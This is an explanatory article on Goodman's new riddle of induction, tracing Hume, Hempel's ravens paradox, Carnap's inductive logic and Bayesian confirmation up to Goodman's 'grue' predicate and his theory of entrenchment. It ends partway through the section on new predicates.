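# Goodman's new riddle of induction and the projectibility of predicates

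## Induction and confirmation before 1946

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science about which descriptions of past cases support predictions about new ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised it in a short paper of 1946 and gave it its familiar form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are either examined before a certain time and green, or not examined before then and blue. Predicting that the emeralds still unexamined at that time are grue therefore means predicting that they are blue, which conflicts with the prediction that they are green. A predicate is *projectible* if its observed instances support applying it to unobserved cases. Nearly everyone agrees that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not, and the riddle is to explain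 the difference.

Goodman's riddle is "new" in contrast to David Hume's older problem of whether experience gives any reason for beliefs about the future. Goodman also aimed it at more recent work by Carl Hempel and Rudolf Carnap, two German-born philosophers in the United States who were trying in the early 1940s to write down exact rules for when evidence supports a hypothesis.

### Hume's problem

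Induction, in the broad sense, is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Hume illustrates it with bread in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*. People see bread's colour and feel its weight, but they do not perceive what makes it nourishing. They have found that bread with a certain appearance nourished them, and they expect the next loaf that looks the same to nourish them too. Hume insisted that the finding and the expectation are two different propositions, and asked what argument leads from the first to the second.

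A deductive proof cannot justify inductive inference, because past cases, however many, do not entail future ones. Such a proof would have to show that it is contradictory to suppose that the sun will not rise tomorrow, or that something exactly like snow will fall from the clouds but taste of salt, and neither supposition is contradictory.

It cannot be an argument from experience either. The fact that reasoning from past to future has worked well so far is a reason to trust it from now on only if what has held so far will go on holding, and that is the assumption in need of support. Hume wrote that arguing this way is "going in a circle". *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Bertrand Russell's 1946 remark that if the problem has no solution, there is "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity".

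Hume allowed that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, but he asked where that authority comes from. In practice, he observed, people expect similar effects from causes that appear similar. He saw that not every similarity supports such an expectation, since eggs look as alike as anything can and nobody expects them all to taste the same. His remedy was a long run of uniform trials, but he gave no rule for picking out the respects in which the trials have to be uniform.

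### The search for a formal logic of confirmation

Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, set out to provide rules for *confirmation*, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis without proving it. Scientists mostly agree on whether a given result counts for or against a given hypothesis, but they have no explicit theory for judging this. People also made valid deductive inferences without a theory before formal logic supplied the rules. Hempel wanted comparable rules for determining whether a given body of evidence confirms a given hypothesis, disconfirms it, or does neither. He did not address Hume's question or look for a method of discovering hypotheses, which he accepted could come from any source, even a dream.

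He wanted the criteria for confirmation to be purely formal, so that whether one sentence confirms another would depend on their logical form and not on their subject matter. Deductive validity works this way, since the inference from "all ravens are black" and "this is a raven" to "this is black" stays valid if "emerald" and "green" replace "raven" and "black" throughout.

The sentences belong to a simple artificial language. It has names for individual things and it has *predicates*, expressions such as "is black" that are true or false of individual things. The *extension* of a predicate is the set of things it is true of. Two predicates can differ in meaning and still be *coextensive*, that is, have the same extension: "is an equilateral triangle" and "is an equiangular triangle" are true of exactly the same figures. A general hypothesis has, in the simplest case, the form

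$$\forall x\,(Px \rightarrow Qx)$$

which reads "for any thing x, if x is P, then x is Q". It rules out one sort of thing only, a P that is not Q.

In Hempel's account, evidence takes the form of an observation report, a finite list of sentences that each affirm or deny an observable property or relation of named things. Such a report can contain "black", "taller than" and "burning with a yellow light", but not "heavy hydrogen". For Hempel, the terms that count as observational depend on the techniques of observation the investigators have agreed to use, and he otherwise took the vocabulary as given.

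### Instances and ravens

The natural first idea is that a generalization gains support from its instances. Hempel took his statement of it from the French philosopher Jean Nicod: a thing that is both P and Q confirms "all P are Q", and a thing that is P but not Q disconfirms it. Hempel added that a thing that is not P is neutral. He then compared "all ravens are black" with "whatever is not black is not a raven". These are logically equivalent, since each rules out non-black ravens and nothing else. Nicod's rule nevertheless gives them different verdicts:

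| Object | "All ravens are black" | "Whatever is not black is not a raven" |
|---|---|---|
| A black raven | confirms | neutral |
| A white raven | disconfirms | disconfirms |
| A lump of coal | neutral | neutral |
| A red pencil | neutral | confirms |

So the rule makes support depend on wording. One can even restate the raven hypothesis as "whatever is a raven and not black is both a raven and not a raven", which can have no instances. Hempel concluded that any acceptable definition of confirmation must meet an *equivalence condition*, which requires that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms every logically equivalent one. His main reason was that scientists use hypotheses as premises in deductions, where equivalent premises are interchangeable. It would be odd if a prediction were well founded when derived from one sentence and baseless when derived from another with the same content.

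The ravens puzzle, or paradox of confirmation, follows from the equivalence condition and the modest assumption that instances of a hypothesis confirm it. A red pencil confirms "whatever is not black is not a raven", so it also confirms the equivalent hypothesis "all ravens are black". So does a green leaf or a yellow cow. A further rewording of the hypothesis shows that a lump of coal confirms it too, as does everything else except a non-black raven.

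Hempel considered blocking the result by reading "all ravens are black" as also claiming that ravens exist, or by attaching a label that restricts its application to ravens. Both changes would upset inferences that scientists make freely, and the first does not suit some respectable hypotheses about extreme conditions that may never occur. He therefore accepted the conclusion and argued that its air of paradox is an illusion. Suppose someone tests "all sodium salts burn yellow" by holding a piece of ice in a colourless flame, which does not turn yellow. This seems worthless as evidence. But if the experimenter did not know what the substance was, saw no yellow, and then found by analysis that it contained no sodium salt, the result would seem to support the hypothesis. The ice test seems worthless because everyone already knows that ice contains no sodium salt. Hempel's notion of confirmation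 sets aside all knowledge beyond the report of the observation, and on that basis the pencil does confirm the raven hypothesis. He credited the basic idea of this reply to Goodman.

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum suggested in 1940 that a non-black pencil also confirms that all ravens are black, but less than a black raven does, because there are far fewer ravens than non-black things. Hempel objected that the comparison depends on what the language treats as an individual. If the individuals are regions of space-time rather than ordinary objects, there are infinitely many regions containing a raven and equally many containing something non-black.

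### Hempel's definition

In the second half of the study, *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, Hempel (1945) proposed that a report confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis holds among the things the report mentions. His example is a report that *a* is a black raven, *c* is black but not a raven, and *d* is neither. If these were the only things in the world, the report would guarantee that all ravens are black, so it confirms that hypothesis.

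To make this exact he defined the *development* of a hypothesis for a finite class of things as what the hypothesis would amount to if nothing else existed. The development of "everybody likes somebody" for two people, *e* and *f*, is "*e* likes *e* or *f*, and *f* likes *e* or *f*". The definition then has two steps:

1. A report *directly confirms* a hypothesis if it entails the development of that hypothesis for the class of things the report mentions.
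2. A report *confirms* a hypothesis if the hypothesis follows logically from sentences that the report directly confirms.

The second step extends support from observed things to unobserved ones. A report that *a* and *b* are emeralds and are green entails the development of "all emeralds are green" for *a* and *b*, and so directly confirms that generalization. The generalization entails that if *c* is an emerald, *c* is green, so the report also confirms this prediction, even though it does not mention *c*. The derivation does not depend on what the words mean. Any other observational predicate true of *a* and *b* could replace "green", and the prediction would change accordingly.

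Hempel also proved that the definition meets certain general conditions. A report confirms whatever it entails; if it confirms some hypotheses, it confirms whatever follows from them; and a consistent report never confirms two hypotheses that contradict each other. He deliberately left out the somewhat appealing principle that evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for any stronger hypothesis that entails it. Added to the others, this principle would let any report confirm any hypothesis, so confirmation could not distinguish good evidence from bad. For example, "*a* is a raven" confirms itself, so it would also confirm the stronger claim "*a* is a raven and Hooke's law holds", and therefore Hooke's law, which is about springs.

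Hempel expected readers to resist one condition in particular, that the same evidence cannot confirm hypotheses that contradict each other. A finite set of measurements of two physical quantities can fit several curves that disagree about the values in between, and the measurements seem to confirm each of them. Hempel granted that one could weaken the condition to allow for this, but he kept the strict version, partly because it limits how strong a hypothesis given evidence can confirm. He credited Goodman with pointing out this advantage. Goodman had also suggested the idea behind the definition, which was to check a hypothesis against only the things mentioned in the report. He had thus helped to build the programme he turned against a year later.

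### Degrees of confirmation and Bayes' rule

Hempel's confirmation relation either holds or does not. Carnap (1945), in *On Inductive Logic*, wanted a number, the degree of confirmation $c(h,e)$ of a hypothesis $h$ on evidence $e$. He understood it as a kind of partial entailment, so that if $c(h,e)=3/4$, then $h$ holds in three quarters of the possible cases in which $e$ holds. The value depends on how the cases are weighted. Carnap's cases are complete descriptions of which individuals have which of the language's basic properties. If every complete description gets equal weight, observations of some individuals have no effect on predictions about others. Even after a hundred things have all turned out to be P, the degree of confirmation that the next one is P is still 1/2. Carnap instead gave equal weight to each statistical distribution of properties, and then divided that weight equally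 among the descriptions that share the distribution. If $s_1$ of $s$ observed things have a property, the degree of confirmation that the next one has it is then $(s_1+w)/(s+k)$, where $k$ is the number of complete combinations of basic properties that the language can express and $w$ is the number of those that include the property in question. In a language with a single basic predicate, three successes out of three give $(3+1)/(3+2)$, or 0.8. Adding a second basic predicate, with no new observations, lowers this to $(3+2)/(3+4)$, about 0.71. The degree of confirmation therefore depends on the language as well as on the hypothesis and the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, likewise treats his confirmation measures as part of a chosen linguistic framework.

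Later philosophers mostly kept the mathematics of probability and gave up the hope of reading the numbers off a language. In Bayesian confirmation theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Confirmation and Induction*, describes as largely the result of that change, probabilities are someone's degrees of belief. Evidence revises them by Bayes' rule:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

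Here $P(H)$ is the *prior probability* of the hypothesis, before the evidence comes in. $P(E \mid H)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. $P(H \mid E)$ is the *posterior probability*, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The evidence confirms the hypothesis if the posterior is higher than the prior.

Suppose a shop has ten bags of marbles. Two hold only blue marbles, and the other eight hold equal numbers of blue and white ones. Someone picks a bag at random and draws three marbles from it, putting each back before drawing the next. All three are blue. The prior for "all blue" is 0.2 and its likelihood is 1. The prior for "half blue" is 0.8 and its likelihood is $1/2 \times 1/2 \times 1/2$, or 0.125. The total probability of three blues is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 0.3$, so the posterior for "all blue" is $0.2/0.3$, or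 two thirds.

The same arithmetic undermines the assumption that instances always confirm a generalization. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good imagined two possible worlds. One has a hundred ravens, all black, and a million other birds. The other has a thousand black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the world with the white raven, so if the two worlds began as equally probable, the probability that all ravens are black falls from a half to about one in eleven. Hempel replied that Good had used outside information, which Hempel's notion of confirmation excludes. The reply is consistent, but it limits how well the definition fits actual inquiry, because inquirers always have outside information.

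Bayes' rule alone cannot decide between hypotheses that give the evidence the same probability. Suppose a joker may have rigged the bag to give blue marbles on the first three draws and white ones from then on. Three blues have a probability of 1 on this hypothesis, as they do on "all blue". The draws therefore do not change the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities, although one predicts a blue fourth marble and the other a white one. After three draws, one can be more probable than the other only if its prior was higher, and the rule does not supply the priors.

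## 1946 to 1955: Goodman's argument that any prediction can be confirmed

Goodman (1946) presented the first version of the riddle in *A Query on Confirmation*, a three-page comment on the new confirmation theories. He imagined drawing one marble a day from a bowl for ninety-nine days, ending on VE day (the Allied victory in Europe, May 1945). Every marble is red, and anyone would expect the next day's marble to be red too. He then introduced a predicate "S", true of a thing if it is drawn by VE day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are both red and S, but if the hundredth marble is S, it is not red.

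The theories Goodman was criticizing treat the two predicates alike. In a language whose only basic predicate is "red", Carnap's formula $(s_1+w)/(s+k)$ gives the prediction that the hundredth marble is red a degree of confirmation of $(99+1)/(99+2)$, or 100/101. If the only basic predicate is "S" instead, the formula gives the same value, for the same draws, to the prediction that the hundredth marble is S, which means that it is not red. Goodman held that the draws add nothing to the credibility of that prediction.

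Hempel, Carnap and their colleagues required the basic predicates of a language to be logically independent, so "red" and "S" could not both be basic in the same language, and no single language would produce the conflicting predictions. Goodman thought this was little help, because the rules permit a language with "S" alone as readily as one with "red" alone, and anyone who used the "S" language would get formal support for the wrong prediction. The problem also arises without dates. Suppose the marbles have numbers that merely identify them, and let "S" apply to anything that is either red and not marble 100, or marble 100 and not red. The other ninety-nine marbles, all red, are again all S.

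Hempel himself supplied another example, after a conversation with Goodman and the logician W. V. Quine. An unfamiliar machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, an observer would be fairly confident that the next three balls will be non-red, non-red and red. Goodman worked out the degree of confirmation of this prediction using a theory that Hempel had published with Paul Oppenheim in 1945. If the individuals are single tosses, one third of them are red, and the prediction gets

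$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{27}$$

or about 0.15, which seems much too low. If the individuals are successive groups of three tosses, there are thirty-two of them, all with the pattern non-red, non-red, red. The prediction that the next group will have this pattern gets a degree of confirmation of 1. Both calculations concern the same observations and the same prediction.

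Goodman argued that it would be fatal to require a report to include everything observed, even though the low figure might seem to result from the first description's omission of the order of the tosses. Suppose the ninety-six tosses had come out in a wholly irregular order. One could then count the whole series as one individual, and the prediction that the next ninety-six tosses will repeat it exactly would get a degree of confirmation of 1. A complete report would also give the date of each toss, and since no date recurs, nothing in the future could repeat what the report describes. Goodman concluded that people do project past patterns into the future, but that they select the patterns by practical criteria that nobody had yet managed to state. He still thought the confirmation theories were valuable, because they could be applied to projectible predicates once somebody had identified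 them.

Goodman had no doubt that projectible predicates really differ from others. In a July 1947 letter to Quine and the philosopher Morton White, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he admitted that he could not define projectibility but said that he could usually tell whether a predicate had it.

### Carnap's reply

Carnap answered in 1947, in an exchange that MacBride (2021) reconstructs in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*. Carnap held that inductive logic applies only to a properly analysed language, whose basic predicates stand for simple properties, meaning properties with no simpler components. A particular shade of blue is simple in this sense, but being a dog is not, because people who recognize a dog at a glance can, if pressed, analyse what they have recognized. "Raven", "milk", "electrically charged" and Goodman's "S" do not qualify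 as basic either. Carnap wrote that "S" must be analysed into its parts even if English had a single simple word for it. This rules out the language in which "S" is the only basic predicate.

He also sorted properties by the vocabulary needed to express them. Expressing a *purely qualitative* property takes basic predicates but no names of particular things or positions. Expressing a *purely positional* property, such as being at a certain numbered position, takes only names. Expressing a *mixed* property, such as being red and not being at position 28, takes both. Carnap tentatively answered Goodman that all purely qualitative properties are projectible and purely positional ones are not. He was "inclined to believe" that mixed properties are not projectible, but thought this needed more investigation. "S" is mixed, because its definition names VE day.

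Carnap treated a date as a position, not as another quality, and this makes a difference. If "drawn by VE day" were a second basic predicate alongside "red", there would be four complete combinations of basic properties, and all ninety-nine marbles would have the same one. Carnap's formula would then give the next marble a probability of $(0+1)/(99+4)$, or 1/103, of being drawn later and red, and the same probability of being drawn later and not red. Given that the next draw comes after VE day, the degree of confirmation of "red" would therefore be only 1/2. This would remove the support for both "S" and "red".

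Goodman replied in the same issue of the journal that he could make no sense of absolutely simple properties. In his view, whether a property is analysable, like whether a body is in motion, depends on the frame of reference. In 1948 Carnap admitted to "a rather uneasy feeling" about absolute simplicity and about his further requirement of completeness, that the language be able to express every purely qualitative property. He hoped to find relative concepts to replace both.

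### Copper, third sons and emeralds

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman compared two generalizations. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, it is more credible that other pieces do, and this supports the hypothesis that all copper conducts electricity. If one man in a room is a third son, it is no more credible that the others are, so this does not support the hypothesis that all the men in the room are third sons. The two hypotheses have the same logical form, and Hempel's definition treats their instances alike. Goodman called a general statement *lawlike* if its instances can confirm it, whether or not it is true. The copper hypothesis is lawlike, while the one about third sons would be true only by accident.

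One explanation is that people rely on more than the single instance of copper. They already know that samples of other materials are uniform in conductivity, and that men who happen to share a room are usually not uniform in birth order. Goodman replied that this knowledge could not rescue Hempel's definition, because under that definition facts about iron or glass have no bearing on a hypothesis about copper, even when someone explicitly includes them in the evidence.

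A grue thing is green if examined before a certain time *t* and otherwise blue. Suppose that all the emeralds examined before *t* are green. Each report that one of them is green then has a parallel report that it is grue. By Hempel's definition, the grue reports confirm "all emeralds are grue" exactly as the green reports confirm "all emeralds are green", even though the two hypotheses make conflicting predictions about emeralds not examined before *t*.

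So far this is the marble argument in new words, but Goodman drew a much more general conclusion from it. If one replaces "blue" with "red" or "hollow" in the definition, the same green emeralds support the prediction that later emeralds will be red, or hollow. The prediction doesn't have to be about emeralds either. Goodman defined "emerose" so that it applies to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses not examined before *t*. Every emerose examined so far is grue. This confirms "all emeroses are grue", and with it the prediction that roses examined later will be blue. With a free choice of both predicates, any observations can support any prediction about anything. Hempel had left out a principle that would let any report confirm any hypothesis, and Goodman showed that the same problem returns if there are no limits on vocabulary.

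On Goodman's definition, whether a grue thing is green or blue depends on whether anyone examines it before *t*, so an emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue. A grue emerald that a miner finds before *t* can stay green for ever, and one that stays in the ground until later can have been blue all along. People often misremember the definition as "green until *t* and blue afterwards", which would make a grue emerald change colour. Boyce, in *On the Equivalence of Goodman's and Hempel's Paradoxes*, acknowledges some controversy about how to understand "grue", but uses the definition based on examination.

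The difference matters because the two versions are open to different objections. One objection to the colour-changing version is that jewellers have watched emeralds for centuries and have never seen one change colour. Another is that a sudden change at *t* would need a cause. (The first objection is doubtful even against that version, since the emeralds jewellers have watched have also never stopped being grue.) Neither objection applies to Goodman's version, which is strange because the emeralds people happen to examine before *t* would have to be exactly the green ones.

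### Defining "green" from "grue"

The usual complaint about "grue", made by Carnap, is that its definition mentions a particular time. Goodman first considered a ban on hypotheses that mention particular things, places or times. A ban that covers only the wording is useless, because "all emeralds are grue" does not mention a time, and one can always replace "man in this room" with an invented predicate true of the same men. Extending the ban to every hypothesis that has a logically equivalent version mentioning a particular would exclude everything, since even "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green".

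The remaining option is to exclude certain predicates, on the ground that it takes a reference to a particular time to explain what they mean. Goodman's answer uses a companion predicate, "bleen", which is true of things examined before *t* just in case they are blue, and of other things just in case they are green. A speaker can begin with either pair of words and define the other:

| Starting from "green" and "blue" | Starting from "grue" and "bleen" |
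|---|---|
| *Grue*: green if examined before *t*, and otherwise blue | *Green*: grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen |
| *Bleen*: blue if examined before *t*, and otherwise green | *Blue*: bleen if examined before *t*, and otherwise grue |

Someone whose first language had the words "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a date to explain "green", but not "grue". Goodman concluded that whether a predicate is qualitative depends entirely on which words one starts with, so being qualitative cannot distinguish projectible predicates from the rest.

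MacBride argues that this misses Carnap's claim. The table shows how to define "green" using "grue" and "bleen". Carnap claimed in 1947 that certain properties are simple whatever language one uses to describe them, and the existence of another set of definitions does not refute this. MacBride finds Goodman's earlier objection, that absolute simplicity makes no sense, more telling. That reading of the exchange seems right, but it leaves Carnap without much of an answer. He had given examples of simple properties and remarked that the concept seemed clear enough for many practical purposes, and within a year he was hoping to do without it. The table also shows that definitions alone cannot reveal which properties are simple. The philosopher Hilary Putnam complained in 1983 that views like Carnap's "merely turn logic into metaphysics". He added that Carnap's degrees of confirmation would also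 depend on whether one takes "length" or "length squared" as basic. Since 1960, philosophers have looked for some other difference between the two sides of the table.

### Does "grue" refute Hempel?

Hempel came to accept that confirmation cannot be adequately defined by the form of sentences alone. In a 1965 passage quoted in Hooker's *Goodman, 'Grue' and Hempel*, he drew this conclusion after adapting Goodman's example to ravens that are "blite", meaning black if examined before *t* and white if not. Yet Hempel had also proved that a consistent report never confirms contradictory hypotheses. If green emeralds confirm both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", either the proof is wrong or the two hypotheses do not really contradict each other.

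In 1967, Hooker looked for a formal contradiction and could not find one. A report that *a* is a green emerald examined before *t* confirms both hypotheses, but they conflict only if some emerald is not examined before *t*. The report even confirms that every emerald is examined before *t*, because the only emerald in it was.

Everyone who hears the example assumes that some emeralds are not examined before *t*, but Hempel's rules exclude this assumption from the evidence because reports consist of statements about named things. One could add to the report a named emerald *b* that was not examined before *t*, without stating its colour. The enlarged report would then confirm neither hypothesis, because it leaves open whether *b* fits them.

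This clears Hempel of inconsistency, but Hooker found a different problem that may be just as bad. Everything in the report was examined before *t*, so any statement about things *not* examined before *t* holds trivially among the things in the report. The report therefore confirms that unexamined emeralds are blue, that they are hollow, and that they are made of cheese. If *t* is a few hours from now, and observers record the times of their observations, Hempel's definition provides no way of choosing between even the wildest claims about tomorrow, which is the situation the inductive sceptic describes.

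Hooker noted that the trouble does not arise for reports that leave out times and places, and suggested that this might be a reason to treat predicates of time and place as special. But treating them as special would not help with Goodman's 1946 language, whose only basic predicate is "S", because reports in that language do not mention dates and still support the wrong prediction.

This kind of trivial confirmation closely resembles the case of the red pencil that confirms "all ravens are black". Boyce, developing a suggestion by the philosopher R. D. Rosenkrantz, argues that the two paradoxes are equivalent. The hypothesis that all emeralds are grue says that emeralds examined before *t* are green and that the rest are not. Green emeralds plainly support the first part, but it is odd that they should support the second. Yet "all emeralds not examined before *t* are not green" is logically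 equivalent to "all green emeralds are examined before *t*", and every green emerald found so far is an instance of that. The odd result therefore follows from the two principles behind the raven paradox, the equivalence condition and the assumption that instances confirm a generalization, and does not require an odd predicate.

Boyce also constructs a version of Goodman's paradox using ravens. Let a bird be "blaven" if it is a black raven or a brown bird of some other kind, and "naven" if it is a brown raven or a black bird of some other kind. If someone has seen many birds, all of them brown and none of them ravens, then every bird they have seen is blaven. "All birds are blaven" implies that all ravens are black, although seeing only brown birds would more naturally suggest that ravens are brown. One can define "black" and "brown" from "blaven" and "naven", just as one can define "green"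 and "blue" from "grue" and "bleen". The definitions of "blaven" and "naven" include no time or place, so a ban on positional predicates would not exclude them.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler had pointed out a difference between the paradoxes. In Hempel's theory, things that are neither black nor ravens support "all ravens are black" and "all ravens are non-black" equally, but seeing one black raven breaks the tie. Before *t*, no observation can break the corresponding tie about unexamined emeralds. Boyce replies that the tie about ravens is just as hard to break for someone who has only ever seen other birds.

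If Boyce is right, Hempel's theory can handle both the ravens and "grue" or neither, whereas Goodman believed that it could handle only the ravens. But Hempel defended his verdict on the red pencil by asking readers to set aside everything they already know about pencils and ravens. Applied to "grue", the same defence would be that, for someone with no other knowledge, green emeralds support the prediction that later emeralds will be blue, which is much harder to accept than the verdict about the pencil.

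### Goodman's reformulation of Hume's problem

In the 1955 chapter on grue, Goodman also argued that justifying induction means saying what distinguishes valid predictions from invalid ones. He thought that no one could guarantee in advance which predictions will come true, and that it was a mistake to ask for this. His model was deduction. People justify a deductive inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences people actually accept. They change a rule if it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this is circular, but he thought the circle was a virtuous one, since the only justification that rules and inferences need is the agreement reached by adjusting them to each other. He thought induction could be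 justified in the same way. Philosophers later called this procedure "reflective equilibrium".

Such agreement between rules and inferences may not be enough, since people who think that a long run of heads makes tails more likely could also achieve it. *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) criticizes Goodman's answer and defends a more ambitious one. It holds that there is a deductive justification of induction relative to one end and an inductive justification of deduction relative to a different end, and that neither is circular.

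Goodman's view of justification made him more sympathetic to Hume than many philosophers were. Hume had said that people's predictions follow habits produced by past regularities. Critics objected that this explains where predictions come from without showing that any of them are justified. Goodman thought Hume was right to answer by describing how people tell good predictions from bad, but that his description was incomplete. Only some regularities produce such habits. The emeralds examined so far have been grue just as regularly as they have been green, yet nobody expects the next one to be grue. Every prediction continues some past regularity, so an account of valid predictions must specify which regularities count. Goodman's proposal for picking them out relied on which predicates people have used in past predictions, a fact that Hempel and Carnap had left out of their theories.

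## 1955: Goodman's answer from the past use of predicates

In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman used the record of past predictions, including their wording and outcomes, to separate projectible hypotheses from the rest. People have made many predictions with the word "green" and almost none with "grue", and Goodman proposed that this difference explains why hypotheses about green things are projectible and those about grue things are not. He revised the details several times in response to critics, and the final version appears in the fourth edition of 1983.

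### Actual projections and entrenchment

The theory deals with hypotheses of the form "all P are Q". At any time, a P that someone has found to be Q is a positive case of the hypothesis, a P that someone has found not to be Q is a negative case, and a P that nobody has checked is an undetermined case. A hypothesis is *supported* if it has some positive cases, *violated* if it has any negative cases, and *exhausted* if it has no undetermined cases left.

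To *actually project* a hypothesis is to adopt it while it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted. A jeweller who has seen forty emeralds, all green, and concludes that all emeralds are green has projected that hypothesis. Someone who adopts it without having seen an emerald has only guessed. Someone who empties a bowl and reports that all the marbles in it were red has not projected a hypothesis either, because there are no marbles left to predict.

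A projection counts if somebody actually adopted the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis was false or unreasonable. If the forty-first emerald turns out to be blue, the jeweller was wrong, but the projection remains part of the record. Every collection of green emeralds seen before *t* also supports "all emeralds are grue", so if Goodman had counted every hypothesis that people could have adopted on their evidence, "grue" would have as long a history as "green". "Green" has the longer history only because people chose the hypothesis that used it and ignored the one that used "grue".

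The *entrenchment* of a predicate depends on how much people have projected it. A familiar predicate can be poorly entrenched, because a word can be common in stories and descriptions but rarely appear in predictions. Goodman admitted that the line between projecting a predicate and merely using it is inexact. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, doubts that this distinction matters much, because in a 1960 reply to critics Goodman treated entrenchment as more or less the same as customary use.

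Strictly speaking, it is the extension of a predicate that becomes entrenched. Goodman wrote, in a passage that Dorst quotes, that "the class it selects is what becomes entrenched". Predictions that French speakers make with "vert" therefore add to the entrenchment of "green", provided the two words are true of the same things. A new word for green things would be as well entrenched on its first day as "green" is now. Giving "grue" a more ordinary-sounding name would not improve its standing, because people have hardly ever made predictions about that class of things under any name.

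### How one hypothesis overrides another

Goodman let the evidence do its work first. Hypotheses that are unsupported, violated or exhausted drop out, however respectable their vocabulary. Entrenchment then serves as a tiebreaker among the survivors, and only where they conflict. Put simply, two hypotheses conflict if they apply to the same thing two predicates that cannot both be true of it. (The exact definition of conflict later became a target for critics.)

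Goodman compares two hypotheses predicate by predicate. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same first predicate, but "green" has a much longer history of projection than "grue". One hypothesis is better entrenched than another if one of its predicates is much better entrenched than its counterpart and the other is at least as well entrenched. The difference has to be large because nobody keeps an exact tally of past projections. If a hypothesis has the better entrenched first predicate but the less entrenched second predicate, neither hypothesis is better entrenched.

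A hypothesis *overrides* another if it meets three conditions:

1. The two hypotheses conflict.
2. It is the better entrenched of the two.
3. It does not conflict with any hypothesis that is better entrenched still.

The third condition prevents a hypothesis that will itself be eliminated from eliminating others. Suppose that hypothesis A is better entrenched than B, and B is better entrenched than C. Suppose also that A conflicts with B, and B conflicts with C, but A and C are compatible. Without the third condition, B would eliminate C for no good reason, since A eliminates B.

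Goodman's three verdicts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, are then as follows:

- A hypothesis is *projectible* if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and all hypotheses that conflict with it are overridden.
- It is *unprojectible* if it is unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden.
- It is *nonprojectible* if it and some conflicting hypothesis are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and neither is overridden.

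The terms "unprojectible" and "nonprojectible" are easy to confuse. An unprojectible hypothesis has been eliminated, while a nonprojectible one conflicts with another hypothesis and neither has been eliminated. Both classifications are relative to a time, because further observations or projections can change them.

### Grue emeralds, grund emeralds and emerubies

Suppose *t* is still in the future and every emerald examined so far is green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are then both supported and unviolated, and both are unexhausted as long as some emeralds remain unexamined. They conflict over the emeralds that nobody will examine before *t*. The green hypothesis is better entrenched, and no still better entrenched hypothesis conflicts with it, so it overrides the grue hypothesis, which is therefore unprojectible.

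If someone had found a blue emerald before *t*, both hypotheses would be violated. Both would be exhausted if people had examined every emerald before *t*, since there would be none left to make predictions about.

If *t* passes and the next few emeralds examined turn out to be blue, they violate "all emeralds are green" and give "all emeralds are grue" several new positive cases. But the grue hypothesis does not become projectible immediately. Another predicate might be true of things examined before *t* if they are green, of things first examined in the year after *t* if they are blue, and of all other things if they are red. During that year, the hypothesis that all emeralds satisfy this predicate has as much support as the grue hypothesis, and neither predicate has much history of use. Both hypotheses are therefore nonprojectible until something else separates them.

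Another invented predicate, "grund", shows why the theory needs a rule for ties. It is true of things examined before *t* if they are green, and of other things if they are round. Green emeralds examined before *t* support "all emeralds are grund", and so the prediction that the remaining emeralds are round. "All emeralds are green" cannot override this hypothesis because the two do not conflict, since an emerald can be both green and round. Whether the hypothesis can be projected depends on what else people know about the shapes of emeralds.

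"Emeruby", an odd predicate for the first position, is true of emeralds examined before *t* and of rubies not examined before *t*. Green emeralds support "all emerubies are green", which predicts that rubies not examined before *t* are green. The result depends on what people know about rubies. One rival uses a similar predicate, "sapphiruby", which is true of sapphires examined before *t* and of rubies not examined before *t*.

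| Hypothesis | Observations before *t* | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are grund | Green emeralds, with no record of their shape | Nonprojectible | It ties with a hypothesis on which the remaining emeralds are square |
| All emeralds are grund | Green emeralds, all square | Unprojectible | "All emeralds are square" overrides it |
| All emeralds are grund | Green emeralds, all round | Projectible | "All emeralds are round" overrides its rivals |
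| All emerubies are green | Green emeralds and red rubies | Unprojectible | "All rubies are red" overrides it |
| All emerubies are green | Green emeralds and blue sapphires, but no rubies | Nonprojectible | It ties with "all sapphirubies are blue" |
| All emerubies are green | Green emeralds and green rubies | Projectible | "All rubies are green" overrides its rivals |

Hypotheses about grund emeralds or emerubies can be projectible, which may seem wrong, but they are harmless in those two rows. If all the emeralds examined so far are round, "all emeralds are grund" makes the same prediction about the rest as "all emeralds are round." Goodman's theory rejects a hypothesis when a better entrenched one contradicts it, not just because its vocabulary is strange.

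### New predicates and inherited entrenchment

Goodman did not want to exclude all unfamiliar predicates, because useful scientific ones such as "conducts electricity" and "is radioactive" were once new. A scientist who finds that several samples of a uranium compound are radioactive can adopt the hypothesis that all samples of it are. If no established hypothesis conflicts with this one, nothing overrides it. Each such projection adds to the entrenchment of "radioactive".

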